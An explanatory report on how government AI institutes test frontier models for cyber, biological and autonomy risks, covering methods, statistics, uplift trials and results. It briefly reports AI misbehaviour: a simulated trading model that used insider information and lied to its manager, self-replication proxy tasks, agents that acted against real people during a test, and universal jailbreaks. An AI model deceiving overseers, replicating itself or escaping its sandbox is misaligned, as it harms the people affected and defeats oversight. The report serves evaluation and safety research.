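# Capability evaluation standards for advanced AI: how government institutes test models and what is disputed

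## What is a capability evaluation, and who runs them?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when a tester makes it try. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can also write code, operate software and work through long tasks. Governments care most about the dangerous abilities: breaking into computer networks, helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and acting for long periods without a person in charge. The United Kingdom set up the first state body for such tests, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. The United States created its own, now best known as CAISI, around the same time. Nine countries and the European Union now compare methods. AI developers and a few independent organisations run similar tests.

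People easily confuse capability evaluations with tests of propensity (a model's tendencies) and tests of safeguards. Suppose a tester puts a model on a closed network that contains a server with a security flaw. In a capability evaluation, the tester tells the model to break into the server, gives it hacking tools, switches off its refusals if possible, and counts how often it succeeds. In a propensity test, the tester gives the model an ordinary job, such as restoring a lost backup, and watches whether it breaks into the server as a short cut without being told to. A safeguard test uses the model as customers get it, with its refusal training, filters and monitoring in place. Someone plays a criminal, and the tester measures how much work that person needs to get the model's help with the break-in.

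The same model can get different results on different types of evaluation. It can be very good at breaking into servers but never do it unasked, or refuse every crude request but comply with a skilled one. Safeguards interfere with capability evaluations because a refusal looks like a failure, which makes a capable model seem harmless. So developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

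Some tests produce findings about both capability and safeguards. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI. On capability, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models get about half of the questions right and the best about 67%. On safeguards, Scale found that models mostly answer even when they recognise that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

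Discussions of these tests often use four terms. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, extra attempts and sometimes further training to bring out a model's full ability. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already had. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger precautions or a halt.

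### Four forms of test

Question sets are the cheapest form of evaluation to run. The tester puts the same questions to every model, and a program, often a second language model with a marking scheme, grades the answers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Models overtook the biology experts early in 2024 and later beat the expert score by as much as 60%. AISI also sets longer written tasks, such as a full laboratory protocol, which it marks out of ten; a mark below five means that the protocol lacks something essential and would not work. The AI Safety Institute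 (2024), as AISI was first called, described question sets as "broad but shallow", a first look that helps testers decide what to examine more closely. Published questions may also end up in a model's training data, which is one reason to keep a set private.

In an agent task, the tester gives the model a job to do, connects it to a scaffold and lets it work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can do no outside damage. In cybersecurity, the job may be a "capture the flag" exercise, where the model has to exploit a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text, or an exercise on a cyber range, which is a mock network. In an early example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, told an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered, and gave no further instructions. In one run, the agent made a plan, found accurate information about the student and drafted a convincing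 email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. In late 2023, the best models finished fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, before any 2026 models were released, the best models finished over 40%.

In expert probing, or "red-teaming", specialists test a model and follow up whatever looks worrying. For the 2023 summit where AISI began, the security company Trail of Bits split a cyberattack into separate tasks, from finding a flaw to stealing data, and compared models with experts on each. It concluded that the models of the day might help a novice with a limited number of those tasks. This conclusion rested on the experts' judgement, because nobody measured how novices did without a model. Red-teaming can also mean trying to bypass a model's safeguards, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test was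 done. In parallel work with the company Faculty AI, users bypassed a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts.

Studies with human participants are the only direct measure of uplift. The tester gives one group the model and another group the ordinary alternative, usually the internet, and compares how they do. In one AISI study, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, and those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that a little over half of the AI group did. The study also tested only written protocols, and someone who can write a workable plan may not be able to carry it out at the bench. Even so, it is better evidence of uplift than a question set can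 give. Scale's research lead described DualChem as a way to study how much uplift a novice could get, but its scores measure the models' answers, not what a novice could do with them. Human studies are slow, though, and a newer model may be out before the results are in. The methods are also still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first draft of guidance, opened for public comment only on 24 November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use in place of "AI".

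### The institutions and what they may do

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a British government team that had been working since April 2023, according to the OECD (2026). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where several countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together on testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues for a state tester because companies' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and because tests that bear on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It started in the science and technology department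 and is now part of the Cabinet Office.

AISI may test models before and after release, and by late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. No law lets it compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it depends on the companies' goodwill. It also has no veto over releases. In 2024 it described itself as "not a regulator", said it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and left release decisions to the developers.

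This may change, because in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in the British approach.

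The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on much of its published work. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change probably follows from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA has been changing its vocabulary under the same order, as shown by its page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), updated in November 2026.

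Under its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It may sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and its agreements with developers also support classified testing. CAISI has no power under the mandate to demand a model or delay a release. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and critics dispute how independent a tester with that duty can be.

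The EU AI Office has legal backing that the British and American institutes lack. It is part of the European Commission and oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has let the Commission evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. Developers do not need the Office's approval before releasing a model.

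Government testers also meet through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding it in November 2024. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it dropped "safety" from its name and AISI became its coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The Network can compare methods and publish advice, but it cannot require anyone to follow that advice. Its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), covers automatically graded tests and leaves agent tasks, expert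 assessment and uplift studies largely to other publications.

Developers have the most freedom of any group that runs evaluations. They hold the models, can test them at any stage of training, and decide what to release, subject to any applicable law.

Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are neither developers nor governments, and they work with whatever access a developer grants. For the Bletchley summit, Apollo built a simulated trading firm and put a model in charge of its portfolio. After a tip about a coming merger, the model traded on the inside information 70% of the time, though it had information that this was illegal, and it frequently lied about it to its simulated manager. This was a single demonstration, and it tested the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. Third-party evaluators have no legal right to enter a company or publish what they find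 there. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks all frontier companies to take in outside evaluators who keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

### What "standard" can mean

The term "evaluation standards" covers four things with very different force. The weakest is a measurement practice, which testers adopt because results are unreliable without it. For example, the Network advises testers to try out prompts on a handful of questions, tune their set-up on roughly 70 to 80% of the question set, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% unseen until the final run. Otherwise they may fit the set-up to those questions and report a score that the model would not reach on new ones.

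A voluntary guideline is a set of such practices that an official body has written down and recommends, but that companies don't have to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which opened for comment as a draft in January 2026, is one example.

A formal consensus standard comes from a recognised standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members have agreed on the text. It is also voluntary, but becomes binding when a contract or law refers to it. In a 2026 report, NIST listed testing and evaluation methods among the areas of AI that urgently need standards.

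The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them. The Act gives little detail on what makes an evaluation good enough. The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires evaluations to have internal validity (the score reflects the model, not a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. The Network also recommends external validity, but does not require it.

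## What is a test meant to show before a model is released?

A developer about to release a model needs to know how much harm the release could cause. No test measures that, because it would require giving the model to millions of people and counting the attacks that followed. Testers instead measure something far narrower, such as how many virology questions the model answers correctly. To reach a decision, they must infer from the score how well the model would do on real tasks, then how much harm a real user could do with its help, and then how much risk would remain with safeguards in place. Each inference depends on an assumption that may be false.

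### From a score to a decision

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Unless the questions are a good stand-in for the work, this score doesn't show that o3 could help with real virology. Experts write the questions in the proper technical terms, but a beginner whose cells are dying may not know what to ask or have the manual skill to follow the answer.

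A poor stand-in can also make a model look harmless. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that scores vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area doesn't rule out a high score in another.

Even if the model can do the work, harm still requires a person who can get the help out of the model, notice when it is wrong and act on it, and who has the materials, the money and the wish to do damage. Testing the model alone reveals almost nothing about such people. Testers therefore need a risk model, an account of how a particular ability could lead to a particular kind of harm, and much of that account is judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future laboratory trial in which AI gave novices a fivefold uplift. They associated that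 result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

A dangerous ability may still be tolerable if safeguards stop the people who would misuse it. By late 2025 the AI Security Institute had found a "universal jailbreak" for every system it had tested, meaning a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Safeguards can still make misuse harder. The institute's experts got past one model's biological safeguards in ten minutes, but needed more than seven hours and a newly invented attack to do the same to a model released six months later, and a novice would probably need far longer.

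Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then cheaply remove the refusal training, and the developer cannot patch the copies. For such a release, the risk with safeguards is close to the risk without them.

Even with a perfect estimate of the remaining risk, someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much to release the model.

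### Why a failure proves less than a success

A single successful break-in to a test server is enough to show that a model can break into at least that kind of server, barring a leaked answer or a marking error. A failure has many possible causes. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have written a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped too early. A negative result therefore depends partly on the tester. After its first year of testing, AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might.

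A model that can sometimes do a task may also fail every attempt by chance. Suppose it makes 50 independent attempts and fails them all. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 5.8%. At any higher success rate, 50 straight failures would be less likely than that, so the tester can rule out rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

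An attacker can often try again, and 20 attempts at a 5.8% success rate give a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need 299 failures in a row to rule out a true rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of the highest rate that can't be ruled out. The AI Security Institute normally repeats each task ten times per model. That is enough to follow a trend across many tasks, but ten failures on a single task are still consistent with a true rate of up to 26%.

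The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the scaffold lacks a tool that the task requires, all 50 attempts fail for the same reason, and the 5.8% is meaningless. The formula accounts for bad luck but not for a weak set-up or a badly chosen task.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and air traffic control. The simplest safety case for AI is the inability argument, in which a developer claims that a model is safe because it cannot do the harm in question. If the claim is true, the model needs no safeguards against that harm, and even publishing its weights would be safe.

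Under *Safety Cases* (2024), a developer has to show that its model fails a set of proxy tasks, even after testers have trained it to pass them. To design the tasks, a red team first works out how users, or the model itself, could cause a disaster if nothing held the model back. The team then chooses tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan.

The argument also depends on the assumptions that this training reliably brings out any ability the model has, that the model will not gain the ability while in use, and that the red team is about as good as the users at finding dangerous strategies. These assumptions are demanding. Millions of users have more time and ideas than any red team, and a model can become more capable after release when someone connects it to new tools or writes a better scaffold.

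Still, the argument was plausible for early models. In November 2024, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) described developers as relying mainly on the argument that their models lacked dangerous abilities, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offered a template for applying it to cyberattacks. A month earlier, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that the argument would stop working, because if models keep improving, they will eventually cross any threshold of dangerous ability, and developers will then have to argue that nobody will be able to use that ability to cause harm.

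Tests can stop providing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability well before anyone shows that the model is dangerous. When models did worse than experts on biology question sets, their low scores helped rule out the danger. METR argues that the same question sets can no longer clearly rule it out now that models outscore experts. High scores don't clearly establish the danger either, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks in such sets are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk.

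The argument weakened with Anthropic's 2026 releases. In June, Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

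Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that by November the company was offering one underlying model under two names. Everyone may use Fable, and the stated reason is that it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. For known weapons, Anthropic's case for general release therefore rests on the safeguards and no longer on the model's inability to help.

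*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should test models without safeguards even when the safeguards alone are enough to make the safety case, because companies also need to plan for the worst case. If a jailbreak spreads or a thief copies the weights, the developer needs to know what the unprotected model can do.

### What uplift trials have found in biology

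Trials with human participants avoid some of the guesswork, and their results so far depend heavily on the kind of work. Models can help novices a great deal with problems on a computer, but the measured help in laboratory work has been small or too uncertain to support a conclusion.

The early trials found little of either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, recounts an OpenAI trial in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild, statistically non-significant advantage over the internet alone. It also describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams with and without a model wrote similarly viable attack plans. Both used models from 2023, so they are very weak evidence about current ones.

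Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models from the first half of 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so users can evidently miss out on a good part of a model's ability.

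*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot trial by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to put a piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a small protein. One group could use OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as well as the internet. With only ten participants, the trial could show only a very large effect.

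The research group Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices who worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

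The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

Too few participants finished for the trial to rule out a benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures tended to favour the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, which gave an estimated gain of 1.42 times on a typical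 task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The most reasonable reading is that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit or none, and that a very large benefit is unlikely.

Models that beat virologists on written tests did little to help novices in the lab. One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by doing and watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which is consistent with this explanation. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better text from better models may not help much.

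In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a different explanation, which is that the models often gave bad advice. With colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they re-examined the transcripts and notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right DNA fragments, but only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, which made laboratory skill look like the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also asked for wrong fragments and used them. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. If those 29 are the proper comparison, the success rate in the lab was as high as 41%.

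That figure is a best case, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, choosing fragments is purely computational, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. They expect that newer trials could find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This is informed opinion, not a measurement, based on their team's combined 60 years or so of bench experience.

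The AI Security Institute's internal studies provide some evidence for the same view. Novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. But the institute gave no figures for a comparison group, and people who are doing well may simply have more to ask about. In the Active Site trial, heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells.

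Two trials published in the second half of 2026 tested models before release, but neither went beyond written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's trial, in which 527 non-experts planned fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. A gain counted as uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

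The trial found no such uplift in biology but some for radiological weapons. Amazon added training data and filters to address this before wider release, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in follow-up tests. The pre-release test served its purpose by finding a problem that the developer could fix. A weakness is that the scores were experts' guesses about whether a plan would work, since nobody could carry one out.

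The other trial, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared Beam, the developer's new model, with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Ten novices used each model to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Nine of the ten using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi. The trial was meant to test whether Beam would add to an existing danger, which is an easier standard to meet than a comparison with the internet. Because nearly everyone scored zero, the trial could not detect much of a difference in either direction. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. For now, the best laboratory evidence concerns models that are well over a year old.

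### Does testing before release come too late?

Careful trials take too long to fit into a release schedule. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to METR, whose account comes from a co-author of the Active Site trial. That trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author proposes large trials about twice a year, with quick tests of each model in between. This would mean accepting some extra risk for a few months, which makes sense only if the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards, and it cannot do that once it has published the weights.

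A more basic objection is that the danger starts before release. A company's own staff use a new model first, and a model with access to the company's code and computers could do damage there. A thief could also steal the weights before the public hears of the model. A test just before release would come too late in both cases.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the objection some support. It considers catastrophic harm that a model might cause through its own misaligned behaviour, and rates such harm as unlikely to come from outside use, compared with use inside the company. If that is right, a test tied to the release date misses most of this danger.

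The objection is much weaker when the concern is misuse. Few people who want to build a biological weapon work at an AI company, and release extends access from the company's staff to the general public. A test just before release is therefore well timed, especially when the release cannot be undone. Harm inside the company can be addressed by testing earlier as well. Anthropic has a review before internal use, and its report covers some unreleased models.

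AISI has suggested testing throughout a model's life: when a model in training overtakes the previous best model, after it gets a major update or a new tool, and when outsiders discover a better way to draw out its abilities. Testing during training is the hardest for outside testers, because the company first has to reveal that the model exists.

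## How does a government institute test a model?

Neither AISI nor CAISI can demand to see an unreleased model, so they need the developer's agreement to test one before release. At first the two institutes worked as partners, agreeing in April 2024 to test advanced models together and to share research, staff and access to models, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. By the end of that year they had jointly tested two American models before release. They reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December.

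By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five American developers. CIO Dive reported that its first partners were OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

The agreements let CAISI test a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do other research with the company. Experts from across government may take part, and CAISI brings them together in the TRAINS Taskforce, which deals with AI and national security. The agreements also allow classified testing, which helps when the only way to judge a model's answer is to compare it with a government secret. NIST's public summary mentions no minimum testing period and no duty to publish the results. An agreement also doesn't protect a company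 from action by other parts of the government. The Department of Defense formally designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, while Anthropic was CAISI's partner.

AISI has separate partnerships with developers, including one with Microsoft that it announced on the same day as CAISI's. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as several Chinese companies do, an institute can download the model without any agreement.

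### Access and time

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and the institute sends its tasks to the model over a connection that the developer provides. The developer may offer a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development, possibly before release. The AI Security Institute often cannot train the model further, which a strict inability argument requires. It acknowledges that, for this and other reasons, it may underestimate what models can do.

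Testers also want safeguards removed, but "reduced safeguards" can mean more than one thing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with American models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of these three without "system-level" safeguards, such as filters that run alongside a model and block dangerous exchanges. These versions still had their refusal training, so their scores may understate what the models can do.

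CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers under its own control, so the test didn't depend on Z.ai's service. A mistake in the installation can make a good model look weak, so CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got the same results. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and, according to NIST (2026), published it on 17 July. A narrower test can be faster. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published joint results a week later (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41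 tasks, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

### From short tasks to a whole attack

AISI's cyber tests range from short exercises to a simulated attack on a company. The short exercises are 96 self-contained tasks, such as exploiting a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would need. An apprentice-level task requires roughly one to three years of experience in cybersecurity, and an expert-level task requires ten or more. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it gave the model five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones.

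The long exercises take place on cyber ranges. The one that AISI cites most often, "The Last Ones", is a mock company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model normally gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten cost less than $1,000. Experts who can build a range are probably scarcer than the money to run the tests. Everything is supposed to stay inside the simulation, but in a July 2026 test AI agents acted against real people and organisations.

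A model's score is hard to interpret without a comparison, so AISI compares models with human experts. Its biology and chemistry tests use the scores of people with doctorates or equivalent experience as a baseline. For cybersecurity, AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

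UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute got the human times for this comparison by timing experts on just over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings for those, so the longest time horizons are the least certain.

Comparisons between models are easier to control, because a tester can give every model the same tasks, scaffold and token budget. CAISI does this with Inspect, a set of testing tools that AISI built and released publicly. Its standard scaffold is a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and continues. Both institutes can therefore use the same tools, though they choose different tasks and budgets.

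### What AISI has found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was its first public account of two years of testing. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by 2025 the best completed about half. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task. On questions about what had gone wrong in a biology laboratory experiment, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher.

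The institute also tested models on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself on to other computers, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. Because the tasks were easier than the real steps, the scores show progress towards self-replication but don't show that a model could do it in the real world.

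The report's estimate of the pace of progress soon went out of date. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 its internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than 2.8 times. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

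Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then far exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the limit. When a model completes every task, the tester can tell that its time horizon is long but not how long. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons.

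AISI's findings on longer attacks also changed. In the December report, models still struggled with multi-stage attacks. On a range with nine goals, they increasingly reached the easiest of the first three but seldom the other two. Four months later, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On expert-level short tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

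With three successes in ten attempts, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, with 95% confidence, if the attempts are independent. AISI drew the suitably limited conclusion that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The test range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result did not show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network.

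Mythos Preview failed at first on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come earlier in the attack, so the failure didn't measure its skill with industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten, up from three. The rise on "The Last Ones" could be luck, since two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

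The episode shows a weakness of testing before release, because the tested version may differ from the one people end up using. A safety judgement based only on the first checkpoint would have included a failure that the next checkpoint reversed.

### How large was the jump?

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do, and noted that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains part of the disagreement. Some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed at close to GPT-5.5's level. On 7 April Anthropic gave a stronger version to the organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Epoch AI treats the newer checkpoint AISI tested as this stronger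 version. If that is right, AISI's first report described a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners received.

Epoch AI combined published scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. These estimates support AISI's finding that both models beat the trend, but they are not a fully independent check, because some of the scores come from AISI's own short tasks and ranges. Which model scores higher also depends on the test. In CAISI's figures, Mythos Preview scored 57% to GPT-5.5's 41% at building attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, but GPT-5.5 led 71% to 66% on capture-the-flag challenges.

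Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find the flaw, and Epoch AI judged the evidence on that much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, but it may also reflect more searching. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and people who search harder will find more flaws even with an older model.

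The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

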